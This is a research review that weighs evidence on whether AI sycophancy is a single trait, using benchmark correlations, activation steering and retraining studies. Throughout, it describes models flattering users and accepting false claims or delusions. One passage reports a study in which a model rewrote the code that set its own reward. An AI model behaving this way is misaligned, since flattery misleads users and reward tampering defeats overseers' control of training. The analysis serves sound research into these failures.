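Merely mentioning a claim can be weak evidence for it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use "suggestibility" for a model's tendency to become more confident in a claim because it appears in the prompt. A model that knows nothing about a man might give a 60% probability that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, a 60% probability that he was born in 1990. These cannot both be right, since they add up to 120%. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin point out that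 this may not be strictly irrational, because each prompt gave the model different information, and people do not usually mention a birth year at random.

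## Whether models rank alike across compliance tests

To find out whether a model that yields to one kind of pressure also yields to others, researchers have to give the same models several tests and compare the rankings. The most direct attempt is Syco-bench, Tim Duffy's benchmark of four tests.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Picking Sides | How far the model sides with the user against a friend in an argument |
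| Mirroring | How far the model's position depends on the user's |
| Attribution Bias | How far the model favours the user's idea over someone else's |
| Delusion Acceptance | How far the model plays along with delusional statements |

Duffy ran the models with and without the system prompts from their providers' web interfaces. Models differed substantially on each test, but the relationships between their scores on different tests were "generally weak".

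Duffy's two possible explanations are that the tests capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or that some of them do not measure it well. Delusion Acceptance, for example, might partly measure how well a model recognises a delusion.

A second version of each test, with new content, would help decide between these explanations. If models kept their ranking on the new version of Mirroring but still ranked differently on Attribution Bias, the two tests would be measuring different things. People could then read the replies and judge whether both behaviors were forms of deference.

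Measurement error could also weaken the relationships. Mirroring and Attribution Bias both depend on a difference, such as how much a model's position changes when the user's does. Differences are often less reliable than the scores they come from, because subtraction removes much of what the scores have in common but leaves the errors of both. Suppose two scores vary equally across models, each has a reliability of 0.90, and their correlation is 0.80. The reliability of the difference is then only

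(0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.50.

Two tests this unreliable could not be expected to correlate above 0.50, even if they measured exactly the same tendency.

### Why two benchmarks disagree about Gemini

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, which tests whether models change their answers when users object, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which mostly concerns personal advice. There are several reasons to be cautious about treating this as strong evidence against a general tendency.

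The benchmarks tested different Gemini models. Fanous and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro for SycEval, and Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 1.5 Flash for *ELEPHANT*. Closely related models can behave differently. For example, *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) found that when users demanded praise, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.15 on a five-point sycophancy scale and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 3.66.

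The differences on SycEval were also small. ChatGPT had the lowest rate, and Gemini's was less than six points higher. Gupta and colleagues shifted two small models' scores by more than that, in opposite directions, just by moving a formatting instruction. SycEval also counts accepting a valid correction as sycophantic, which can raise a model's rate.

SycEval compared only three models, and their order was roughly the reverse of their order on ELEPHANT. Claude came between Gemini and ChatGPT in SycEval and on most of ELEPHANT's measures. With so few models, the reversal could easily be due to chance.

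Cheng and colleagues give other examples to support their conclusion that types of sycophancy are "not straightforwardly correlated". One is that an earlier study found little factual sycophancy in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while their own study found high rates of social sycophancy in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But this compares average levels of sycophancy, not how models rank. Like most of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more sycophantic than people, but it was at or below the models' average on ten of ELEPHANT's eleven measures. It was therefore fairly resistant relative to other models, as we would expect if sycophancy were a general tendency.

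Their comparison of two Llama models is more relevant because it concerns a difference between models. The 8-billion-parameter model had twice the factual sycophancy rate of the 70-billion-parameter one, but their social sycophancy scores were similar. However, two models from one family are weak evidence about models in general.

### Correlations among ELEPHANT's scores

Nobody seems to have published a factor analysis of compliance tests across many separately trained models. But Cheng and colleagues published scores for 11 models on several kinds of social sycophancy, which are enough to calculate some correlations.

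They distinguish four kinds of sycophancy. Validation means affirming the user's feelings or perspective, and indirectness means hedging instead of giving clear guidance. Framing means accepting the assumptions in a user's question. Moral sycophancy means taking the user's side in a conflict, whichever side that is.

To measure the first three, the researchers used GPT-4o to judge whether each reply showed the behaviour, then subtracted the rate in human-written replies from the model's rate. The prompts included 3,027 requests for general advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had decided that the poster had behaved badly in all 2,000 cases.

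The moral measure used 1,591 conflicts, each described from both sides. For each description, the model had to answer with a fixed abbreviation indicating whether the user was in the wrong. Its score was the share of conflicts in which it told both parties they were not in the wrong.

| Scores compared across 11 models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Validation and indirectness | 0.11 |
| Validation and framing | 0.08 |
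| Indirectness and framing | 0.93 |
| Moral sycophancy and validation | −0.04 |
| Moral sycophancy and indirectness | 0.61 |
| Moral sycophancy and framing | 0.52 |

(Validation, indirectness and framing are the scores for general advice.)

The models that hedged most also accepted the most assumptions, and they tended to clear both parties in a conflict more often. Emotional validation was almost unrelated to these three behaviours. The figures suggest three related behaviours and a separate one, rather than one general tendency or four unrelated ones.

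The 0.93 correlation may be partly an artefact, because the same AI judge assessed both behaviours in the same replies. A vague reply also leaves less room to challenge an assumption. The correlation between indirectness and moral sycophancy is harder to explain this way, because the moral score came from different prompts and was calculated without a judge. That correlation is 0.61, but with only 11 models its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.88. Even this interval treats the models as independent, although three are Llama models and two are Mistral models. DeepSeek-V3 is a clear exception to the pattern, as it was among the most direct models when giving advice but cleared both parties in 65% of conflicts.

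The scores also show whether models kept their ranking when the prompts changed from general advice to posts by people who had behaved badly.

| Behaviour | Correlation, all 11 models | Without Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| Indirectness | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Framing | 0.62 | 0.09 |

Indirectness looks like a stable difference between models. The result for framing depends almost entirely on Gemini, which accepted users' assumptions much less often than the other models in both sets and, when the user had behaved badly, even less often than people did. Among the other ten models, the rankings on the two sets are almost unrelated.

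Models' rankings on validation did not carry over from one set to the other. Qwen2.5-7B validated users least of all the models when they wanted general advice, but second most, after GPT-4o, when they had behaved badly. There were thousands of prompts, and the 95% margins of error were below 0.04, so too few prompts cannot explain this. The small number of models is a more serious problem, because leaving out Qwen alone raises the correlation for validation from −0.14 to 0.29.

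Gemini's results show why an overall ranking can mislead. Cheng and colleagues call it consistently the least sycophantic model, which fits one result: when users had behaved badly, Gemini validated them about as often as people did. But on general advice, five of the other ten models validated users less often than Gemini did.

### What researchers call sycophancy

Different tests of sycophancy may measure different things partly because researchers use the word for different behaviours. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours studied in them in two ways. The first is whether the model responds to the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person (their abilities or emotions). The second is whether it does so explicitly, as when it praises an essay, or implicitly, as when it leaves out a criticism. The table shows how many papers covered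 each combination, and some papers covered several.

| | Factual claims | Opinions | Abilities and character | Emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

About 78% of these entries concern the user's position. Only one paper covers implicit deference to the user's abilities, such as lowering the standard for feedback without openly praising the work. An overall sycophancy score built from the published tests would therefore mostly measure agreement with claims and opinions, and could miss a separate tendency to flatter or comfort.

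Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts in AI sycophancy and related fields. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they disagreed about which behaviours count. Most counted siding with a user's position as sycophancy, whether it was open or subtle. They reliably recognised behaviour directed at the person only when it was open, as with flattery. They were divided about softened feedback and a reassuring tone. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) warns that different concepts of sycophancy limit comparisons between studies.

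Despite this evidence, the behaviours could still be related in models. Fever and coughing are different symptoms, and doctors measure them differently, but they often occur in the same patients. To find out whether the behaviours called sycophancy also occur together, researchers need to score the same models on several tests.

### An audit of eight Gemini models

Keough's audit tested eight Gemini models from three generations (2.0, 2.5 and 3.0) for several kinds of sycophancy. It used 350 prompts in seven categories and collected 8,830 responses. The models answered under three conditions: with no added instructions, with a short instruction to challenge false premises, and with a longer procedure for checking the user's claims. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, one of the models tested, scored each response from 1 to 5 for sycophancy. The following averages are for the condition with no added instructions.

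| What the user does | Average sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Demands praise for their intellect or abilities | 3.27 |
| Seeks approval for a lifestyle choice | 2.32 |
| Uses flawed logic or mathematics | 2.29 |
| Claims authority for a false statement | 1.98 |
| Assumes something false about the world | 1.94 |
| Seeks approval for past unethical behaviour | 1.81 |
| Asks for help with an unethical plan | 1.72 |

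Keough concludes from these averages that vulnerability depends on the category and is not uniform. Average vulnerability does differ by category, but evidence for a general trait would come from models ranking similarly across categories, which the averages do not show.

In the audit, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average sycophancy score both for demands for praise (4.15) and across all seven categories (2.86). It scored higher than both Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Flash in every category except false claims of authority, which is roughly what a general tendency would produce. But the ranking was not the same in every category. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite was the least sycophantic when users demanded praise (2.41), while Gemini 2.0 Flash was the least sycophantic overall (1.86).

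Eight models from one developer are still a poor sample for this question. All three 2.5 models scored higher than the other five when users demanded praise, probably because those three share much of their training.

### Correlations from a single judge

The judge in Keough's audit scored each response for sycophancy, for untruthfulness and for how far it carried out the user's request. Higher scores were worse on all three scales. Sycophancy correlated with untruthfulness at 0.40 and with carrying out the request at 0.36, and the other two correlated with each other at 0.32. Keough takes these figures as evidence that failures cluster.

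But these correlations are across responses, not models, so they are not evidence of a trait on which models differ. For example, the short instruction lowered average sycophancy from 2.21 to 1.16. If it also made responses more truthful, that alone would produce a positive correlation.

The judge may also have inflated the correlations. It gave all three scores in a single call, so it might have rated a response that sounded flattering as less truthful without separately checking the facts. Keough acknowledges that the data cannot distinguish this halo effect from a real relationship. The correlations with untruthfulness also depend on the 6% of responses that received less than the best possible truthfulness score.

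Keough then tested how much of the variation in sycophancy scores a simple verdict on whether the model complied could explain. A response counted as compliant if at least two of the judge's three votes rated it 4 or 5 for carrying out the request. This verdict explained 29% of the variation. Using the full scores for carrying out the request would add little, since any formula based on them could explain at most 35%.

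One of the prompts helps explain the gap. A user claimed to have invented a colour called "Blellow" and asked the model to say it was a breakthrough and not a delusion. The model agreed enthusiastically and called the user a visionary. The judge gave this response the maximum sycophancy score but did not record it as compliance in the verdict, because there was no harmful request to carry out. Three more AI judges joined the original one in scoring a sample of 1,200 responses. The four judges noted that the user had asked for nothing harmful in 51.8% of votes on lifestyle choices, but only 0.2% of votes on unethical plans.

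The 29% figure is therefore good evidence that refusing a harmful request and avoiding flattery are separate behaviours within a single response. It does not show whether the models that flatter most also refuse least. To test that, Keough would need each model's average on both measures, preferably with different prompts and judges for each measure.

The measured correlation between sycophancy and carrying out the request also depends on who scores the responses. On 73 responses rated by both people and the original AI judge, it was 0.71 in the human ratings and 0.07 in the judge's. The three additional AI judges gave 0.23, 0.26 and 0.41 on the larger sample. The human ratings deserve little weight, because the five raters were Keough, three family members and one other person, and they agreed poorly on how sycophantic a response was. But if the correlation can vary this much between raters,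 a researcher who uses only one cannot tell how much of it comes from the models.

### What a rating scale for chatbots measures

A factor analysis can have the same problem, as in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), which aimed to measure sycophancy in conversations that have no right answer. Participants read a conversation between a user and a chatbot, then rated statements about the chatbot such as "Showed excessive flattery".

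The final eight statements form three factors: uncritical agreement (supporting the user's views without questioning them), obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please), and excitement (enthusiasm for the conversation). The three were positively correlated, and Rehani and colleagues also found evidence for a general factor. It accounted for about 70% of the variation in total scores in a sample of 291 people and 61% in another of 295.

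The analysis compared individual ratings, each from one person who had read one conversation, rather than the average behaviour of different models. The factors therefore describe which impressions of a chatbot readers tend to form together, and they are compatible with any pattern of differences among models. This means the result is not evidence of the general tendency that syco-bench failed to find, although it looks similar.

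The design also made the factors correlate. Before these conversations took place, researchers had instructed the chatbot either to be agreeable and flattering or to challenge the user. In the first of the two samples, the flattering chatbot scored 1.76 points higher on uncritical agreement and 1.65 points higher on obsequiousness. If the two groups were equal in size, this difference contributes

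(1.76 / 2) × (1.65 / 2) = 0.73

to the covariance between the two factors, a measure of how far they vary together. The total covariance was about 0.89, so the instruction accounts for roughly 82% of it. Among people who read chatbots with the same instruction, the correlation between the factors falls from 0.61 to about 0.22. In the other sample, it falls from 0.49 to about 0.27.

Much of the apparent link between agreement and flattery therefore comes from an instruction to agree and flatter. To study differences between models, a researcher could give many models the same user messages, average each model's ratings, and correlate the averages.

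Rehani and colleagues also had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and the results suggest a halo effect. People rated the flattering chatbot about 0.4 points higher on excitement than the challenging one, while the AI raters scored it 1.9 to 2.2 points higher. For uncritical agreement, the gap was 1.2 to 1.8 points in people's ratings and 2.2 to 2.6 points in the AI ratings. The AI raters seem to have rated the flattering chatbot as more uniformly sycophantic than people did, although they read many more of the conversations.

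### Enthusiasm for fraudulent investments

Models may also be much less compliant in some domains than in others. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) tested seven models as financial advisers in 3,360 conversations about 12 investments, some of them fraudulent. In half the conversations, the user already seemed enthusiastic. Before the experiment, Powdthavee registered a prediction that this enthusiasm would weaken the models' warnings.

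Users' enthusiasm did not weaken the warnings about high-risk investments, which averaged 4.64 out of 5 when the user was enthusiastic and 4.57 when the user was neutral. Under further pressure, models reversed their position and endorsed an investment in only 9 of 3,350 observations (0.27%). Powdthavee suggests that safety training may override the tendency to please when the signs of harm are clear. The models may also have been so certain of their answers that pressure had little effect, as with an obviously false sum.

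Reversals were too rare to rank the models, so they provide no evidence about a general tendency. The strength of the warnings differed considerably between models, which makes it a more useful measure. The table shows how much warnings about the high-risk investments weakened after the user first pushed back.

| Model | Average fall in warning strength |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.33 |
| Llama | 0.79 |
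| GPT-4o | 0.52 |
| Claude | −0.10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.24 |

A negative number means the model's warnings became stronger. Gemini gave way least, followed by Claude and then GPT-4o. These model families mostly rank in the same order on ELEPHANT, and in the reverse order on SycEval. So investment fraud and personal advice may rank the three families the same way, even though their average compliance seems very different. With only three families, and different versions of Gemini, this match could easily be luck.

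Gemini resisted pressure but was not the most cautious adviser. On the medium-risk investments, its initial warnings averaged 1.93, compared with 3.60 for Claude. Powdthavee attributes these weaker warnings to poor judgement of less obvious risks, since they appeared before the user applied any pressure. Measuring only the final warning would confuse this poor judgement with compliance.

### Changing the language or the form of pressure

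Some influences on compliance seem to have similar effects across many topics. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six small models on 33 topics in 38 languages. All six were more sycophantic in languages that were almost absent from their training, and the increase was similar for harmless and dangerous topics. For Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, sycophancy rose by 18.2 percentage points on neutral topics and 19.8 on topics such as illegal activities.

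This is evidence that a change of language can affect compliance across domains within one model, but it does not show that the models ranked in the same order on every topic. The researchers also measured which of two prepared responses, one sycophantic and one not, each model assigned a higher probability, rather than having the models write their own replies.

The form of the pressure can change the ranking even when the questions stay the same. Alonso Cancela (2026), in *Analysis of Sycophancy Across Questioning Styles*, tested three models on 676 factual questions, using similar misleading messages either singly or in succession. Llama 3.3 70B resisted single messages significantly better than the other two models, but complied as often as they did when the messages came in succession. This result fits the idea that each model has its own pattern of compliance across situations better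 than the idea that each has a fixed level. However, the thesis compared only three models and did not check its AI judge against human ratings.

A general ability to reason might still make some models more resistant to every kind of false suggestion. In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested this by giving models probability problems along with a wrong answer that the user supposedly believed. The wrong answer alone reduced accuracy by an average of 11%, and adding an argument written by the researchers reduced it by 7%. When they instead added another model's mistaken solution, accuracy fell by 34%.

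Models that solved more problems without suggestions differed only slightly from weaker models in how much accuracy they lost. Some of the best, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were very vulnerable to mistaken solutions from other models. However, Avena and colleagues measured the loss in percentage points, and weaker models have fewer points to lose. If one model falls from 84% to 56% and another from 30% to 20%, both lose a third of their correct answers, but the better model loses 28 points and the weaker one only 10. Models that reason well may therefore have a real advantage that this comparison doesn't show.

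## What internal representations and retraining reveal about shared causes

Correlations across models can show whether compliant behaviours occur together, but not why. Two behaviours might come from one process inside a model, or from separate processes that the same training strengthened. To find out which, some researchers alter a model's internal state while it replies, and others retrain a model to change one behaviour and check what else changes.

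### Finding a direction by subtracting averages

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, each list contains 3,584 numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions. If a behaviour leaves a consistent trace in the activations, the points for replies that show it should lie, on average, to one side of the points for replies that do not.

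To find that side, researchers average the activations for each set of replies and subtract:

w = mean(activations with the behaviour) − mean(activations without it).

The result, w, is a direction in the space. Suppose a model had only two activations per layer, and they averaged (4, 5) in replies that praised the user and (1, 1) in replies that did not. The direction for praise would be the difference between these averages, (3, 4).

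This direction might only be a by-product of praise, so researchers test its effect by adding or removing it. Adding it to the activations while the model writes is called steering. If the activations are (5, 5), adding the direction once gives (8, 9). Removing it means subtracting the part of the activations that lies along it, which here leaves (0.8, −0.6). If adding the direction makes the model praise more, the direction probably plays some causal role in praise. If it also makes the model accept more false claims, the two behaviours probably have a cause in common.

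Steering can also disrupt a model in ways that look like a change in behaviour. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) steered SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B along a sycophancy direction. In the layers that responded most strongly, adding the direction and subtracting it seemed to move the scores the same way. If the direction simply controlled how sycophantic the model was, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects.

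### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, looked for separate directions for three behaviours. Sycophantic agreement means repeating a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and genuine agreement means repeating a true one. Sycophantic praise means flattering the user, whether or not the claim is true. The researchers used one set of arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual statements on subjects such as cities and Spanish vocabulary. They varied the truth of the claim and the presence of praise independently, and kept only questions the model reliably answered correctly when the user made no claim.

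They compared directions using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat in later layers. The model therefore seems to represent agreement in general before it distinguishes agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones. The cosine between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 throughout. In a space this large, we would expect unrelated directions to have a cosine near 0. The pattern was similar in four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

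The researchers then steered three of the models. The figures are average changes across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction | Change in the targeted behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
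| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This is good evidence that praise and agreement are separable. The models almost never accepted false claims before steering, so acceptance had plenty of room to rise. If a single direction for pleasing the user caused both behaviours, steering towards praise should have made the models accept more false claims. Acceptance hardly rose in the Qwen models. The separation is less clear in Llama, where steering towards praise changed another behaviour by 7.9 points.

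The evidence that the two kinds of agreement are separable is weaker than the table suggests, because a single general tendency to agree could have produced much the same figures. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially all the true claims and almost none of the false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. But a general push to agree would also have raised agreement only with false claims, since agreement with true ones was already at its maximum, and a general push to disagree would have lowered agreement only with true ones.

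A harder test on 2,451 prompts about common misconceptions avoids this problem because both kinds of agreement had room to change. Qwen3 30B initially agreed with false claims in 49.8% of replies and with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the sycophantic direction raised agreement with false claims by 2.9 points and with true claims by 0.1. Adding the genuine direction raised agreement with false claims by 0.9 points and with true claims by 2.9. These results suggest that the two directions are different, but the effects are small even though the researchers added a much larger multiple of each direction than before.

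The results were mixed in conversations where the user kept pressing a false belief over several turns. The sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model reversed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 per conversation, and neither affected praise.

Steering with a direction that does not separate the two kinds of agreement can reduce both, as Buchan (2026) found in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. Buchan calculated a single direction from all of Llama 3 8B's agreements and disagreements on a set of topics. The user took each side of every topic in turn, for example preferring cats to dogs and then dogs to cats. On seven of the 25 topics, the model agreed with both sides more than 60% of the time. Before steering, the model agreed over 90% of the time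 both with statements on these seven topics and with true statements, such as that the Earth is round. Steering towards disagreement cut agreement by 89% on the seven topics and by 14% on the true statements.

Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement occupied largely different regions of the activation space, as Vennemeyer and colleagues would predict. But the single direction overlapped equally with both, so it could not target either one separately. The difference between 89% and 14% may reflect how strongly the model favored one answer to each question. It probably has a strong preference for a round Earth and almost none between cats and dogs. The same push would then reverse its answer about cats and dogs much more often than its answer about the Earth, as in De Marez and colleagues' account of flips.

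Vennemeyer and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" as if it were one thing. A direction calculated from a mixture of behaviours overlaps with the direction for each, so adding it can change them all even if they have different causes.

### Three proposed modes of sycophancy

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by the reason for agreeing instead of by what the model says. They proposed three modes: agreeing to keep a relationship warm, to win approval, and to avoid conflict. They wrote a system prompt describing a character for each mode, and another for a balanced, honest character. Gemma 2 9B then responded as each character to the same 948 situations involving social pressure. In one, a respected mentor praises an artwork with obvious weaknesses.

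The researchers recorded the activations at the end of each prompt, before the model replied. They subtracted the balanced character's activations in the same situation to isolate the effect of changing the character. At layer 18, a clustering method without character labels grouped the activations perfectly by character. From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier identified the character with 100% accuracy.

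The characters were much harder to tell apart by their replies. Choosing among these four and a fifth character instructed to resist sycophancy, an AI judge identified the right one 57.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A different AI judge scored 57.5%.

| Reason for agreeing | Identified from the reply | Effect reproduced by adding eight directions |
|---|---|---|
| Winning approval | 72.0% | 98% |
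| Keeping the relationship warm | 48.6% | 86% |
| Avoiding conflict | 18.7% | 40% |

(The identification rates are from the first judge.)

For the last column, the researchers added each mode's eight main directions to the balanced character's activations and measured how much of the mode's effect appeared. The 98% for winning approval is fairly reliable, but the other two figures are not, because the results varied enormously between situations.

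Removing even 32 of a mode's directions had little effect. After allowing for the effect of removing random directions, it changed the model's predictions less than 7% as much as wiping out the whole layer did. So the directions can help produce a mode, but the model does not depend on them. It probably carries much of the same information elsewhere.

The largest changes from the balanced character pointed in nearly the same direction for all three modes and accounted for about 40% of the variation. The modes differed along weaker directions. They also relied on much of the same machinery. Of the 96 attention heads tested (components that carry information between words), 26 mattered more for keeping the relationship warm than for the other modes, but none mattered more for winning approval or avoiding conflict. This pattern resembles a general factor with smaller specific factors, but it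 describes one model playing several characters rather than differences between models.

The character descriptions may have produced both parts of this pattern. The activations came after the system prompt, so a classifier could succeed just by detecting which of four fixed texts the model had read, whereas the judges saw only the replies. The gap between 100% and 57.8% is therefore not evidence that the model has motives that don't show in its replies. The common direction may also reflect the content of the descriptions. In all three sycophantic ones, the character adjusts its position for social reasons, while in the balanced one it maintains its own perspective.

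Jain and colleagues checked for this by writing 80 situations with no character description. Some involved a distressed person seeking reassurance, some a chance of promotion or recognition, and some a hostile person who might retaliate. The rest were neutral. A new classifier separated the three sycophantic modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But the researchers acknowledge that patterns in the text may explain the separation, and the classifier could have been recognising distress, ambition or hostility.

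A better check is to test a classifier trained on the characters on these situations. At layer 18, its accuracy was 35%, compared with 33% by chance. Accuracy rose to 58% once the researchers put the two sets of activations on a common scale, and it reached 82% at layer 22. So the model's representations of a person who fears conflict and of a story about a hostile person have something in common. The shared element could be a reason for agreeing, or just the idea of conflict. Steering the model from one mode to another would help distinguish these explanations, but the researchers have not yet tried it.

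### Directions for personality and for critical characters

In an earlier paper, *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025), the same researchers calculated directions for sycophancy and six personality traits in four small Llama and Qwen models. The sycophancy direction was most similar to the one for extraversion, although one might have expected agreeableness. It also resembled the direction for honesty and humility, which is odd because people low on that trait are more likely to flatter. The similarities may partly reflect the wording of the examples, since an extravert and a flatterer might both sound enthusiastic. The paper is preliminary and includes no steering tests.

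Two nearly perpendicular directions can change the same behaviour, so similarity between directions is an unreliable guide to behaviour. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) compared directions for critical characters with one made specifically for sycophancy, and found that steering towards the critical characters also reduced sycophancy in two models. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes research in which directions associated with doubt and scrutiny reduced sycophancy 68–98% as much as the targeted direction did, despite being nearly perpendicular to it.

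Some kinds of compliance may have no usable direction. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* failed to find one for giving way after a user objects. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) studied correct answers that became incorrect after an objection and looked for the parts of the model where steering worked best. If the relevant signal is in a few attention heads, a search of a whole layer's output could miss it. Failing to find a common direction is therefore weak evidence that two behaviours have no common cause.

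### Changing one behaviour and measuring others

Retraining can change a model more broadly than steering one layer can. Researchers can also use it to test generality directly, by training a model to change one behaviour and then measuring others that the training did not target. If compliance is general, those should change too.

In an early example, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained a model on a series of tasks in which it could earn rewards in unintended ways, from political sycophancy to more serious exploits. In a small share of later tests, the model rewrote the code that set its own reward, which it had not been trained to do. Retraining it to behave well on the early tasks reduced but did not eliminate this tampering.

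The result suggested that training on mild misbehaviour can lead to worse misbehaviour. But the model may have learned a general tendency to exploit rewards rather than to comply, because no user had asked it to tamper with its reward. Researchers later found that training on narrow material such as insecure code or bad advice could also cause much broader misbehaviour. More recent experiments test compliance more directly because they measure whether models go along with users.

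Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, took 3,667 pairs of messages from real conversations and rewrote each reply to sound warmer without changing its content. They retrained five models, including GPT-4o, on these pairs, then tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

The warm models made more errors than the originals on all four kinds of question, with increases of 4.9 to 8.6 percentage points. When the user stated a false belief, the gap was 11 points. It was already about 7 points when the user stated no belief, so only the additional 4 points or so are evidence of greater deference. The warm models were also especially unreliable when the user expressed sadness.

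Warmth training made the models warmer and more likely to agree with false beliefs, but they refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics were also mostly unchanged. The refusal result is evidence against a single tendency that governs every kind of compliance, although less obviously harmful requests might have given a different result.

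The researchers also trained two of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. These models' error rates changed by between a 3-point rise and a 13-point fall, so retraining alone does not explain the effect of warmth. Using a system prompt to tell these two models to be warm also increased errors, but less consistently.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* describes training a model to express or suppress 20 randomly chosen values. Rewarding "self-expression" produced more inappropriate agreement than penalising it, while rewarding "clinical precision" produced less. Training that does not target agreement can therefore increase or decrease it, depending on whether the rewarded replies are agreeable.

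In their character experiments, Shah and colleagues changed the system prompt instead of the weights. In nine of their 13 models, more agreeable characters endorsed the user's opinion more often. But in those nine models, the average character was less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, endorsed 36% of opinions as an assistant but an average of 5% in character. A prompt can therefore greatly affect sycophancy for reasons that have little to do with how agreeable the character is. Some of the drop may come from the keyword-based scoring, which could have missed agreement expressed in a character's own style. The study measured only agreement with opinions, so it cannot show whether agreeable characters also overpraise or carry out harmful requests more often.

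Another way to change a model is to delete some of its weights. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) used factual questions to select the weights to delete, then tested the model with different questions, wording and kinds of pressure. With more natural wording, deletion reduced the share of answers that flipped from 54.2% to 35.7%. Steering reduced it only to 52.7%, while one system prompt reduced it to 27.0%. Deleting random weights of similar size had no effect. The selected weights therefore seem to contribute to factual yielding in several situations. This is evidence of a common cause within only one domain, because all these tests measured whether the model changed its answer to a question.

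Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used this method to reduce both agreement with users' wrong answers and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Because they trained for each separately, their results show that one method can reduce both problems, but not that reducing one also reduces the other.

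### What retraining cannot show about a trait

Even when training on one behaviour changes another, existing models may not differ along a single trait. In an invented example, three models yield on 10%, 20% and 30% of factual questions and overpraise in 70%, 60% and 50% of replies. A researcher trains a copy of each to be warmer. Both rates rise by 20 points in every copy, but the models that yield more still overpraise less.

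| Model | Factual yielding | Overpraise |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% |
| B | 20% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 50% |
| A, warm | 30% | 90% |
| B, warm | 40% | 80% |
| C, warm | 50% | 70% |

The training has moved both behaviours in the same direction every time. But among the original models, those that yield more overpraise less, with a correlation of −1, and the same is true among the warm copies. If the researcher treated all six models as separate respondents, the correlation would become +0.2. That change would come entirely from the decision to train warm copies, since the original models would rank the same as before on both behaviours.

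Transfer shows that the two behaviours can share a cause. Whether that cause produces a trait depends on whether it also varies in developers' ordinary training. If all developers train for about the same amount of warmth, other differences between the models will determine how the two behaviours correlate.

### Why separate directions can coexist with correlated behaviour

Behaviours that have separate directions within a model can still be correlated across models. A car's brakes and lights are separate systems, and a mechanic can repair one without touching the other, but both are more likely to work if the owner has the car serviced regularly. Across many cars, the condition of the brakes would therefore predict the condition of the lights.

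Steering shows what happens when researchers change one part of a model and leave the rest alone, but it does not show which parts tend to be strong or weak in the same models. Even if Vennemeyer and colleagues are right that praise and agreement have separate directions, models that overpraise could still be the ones that accept the most false claims.

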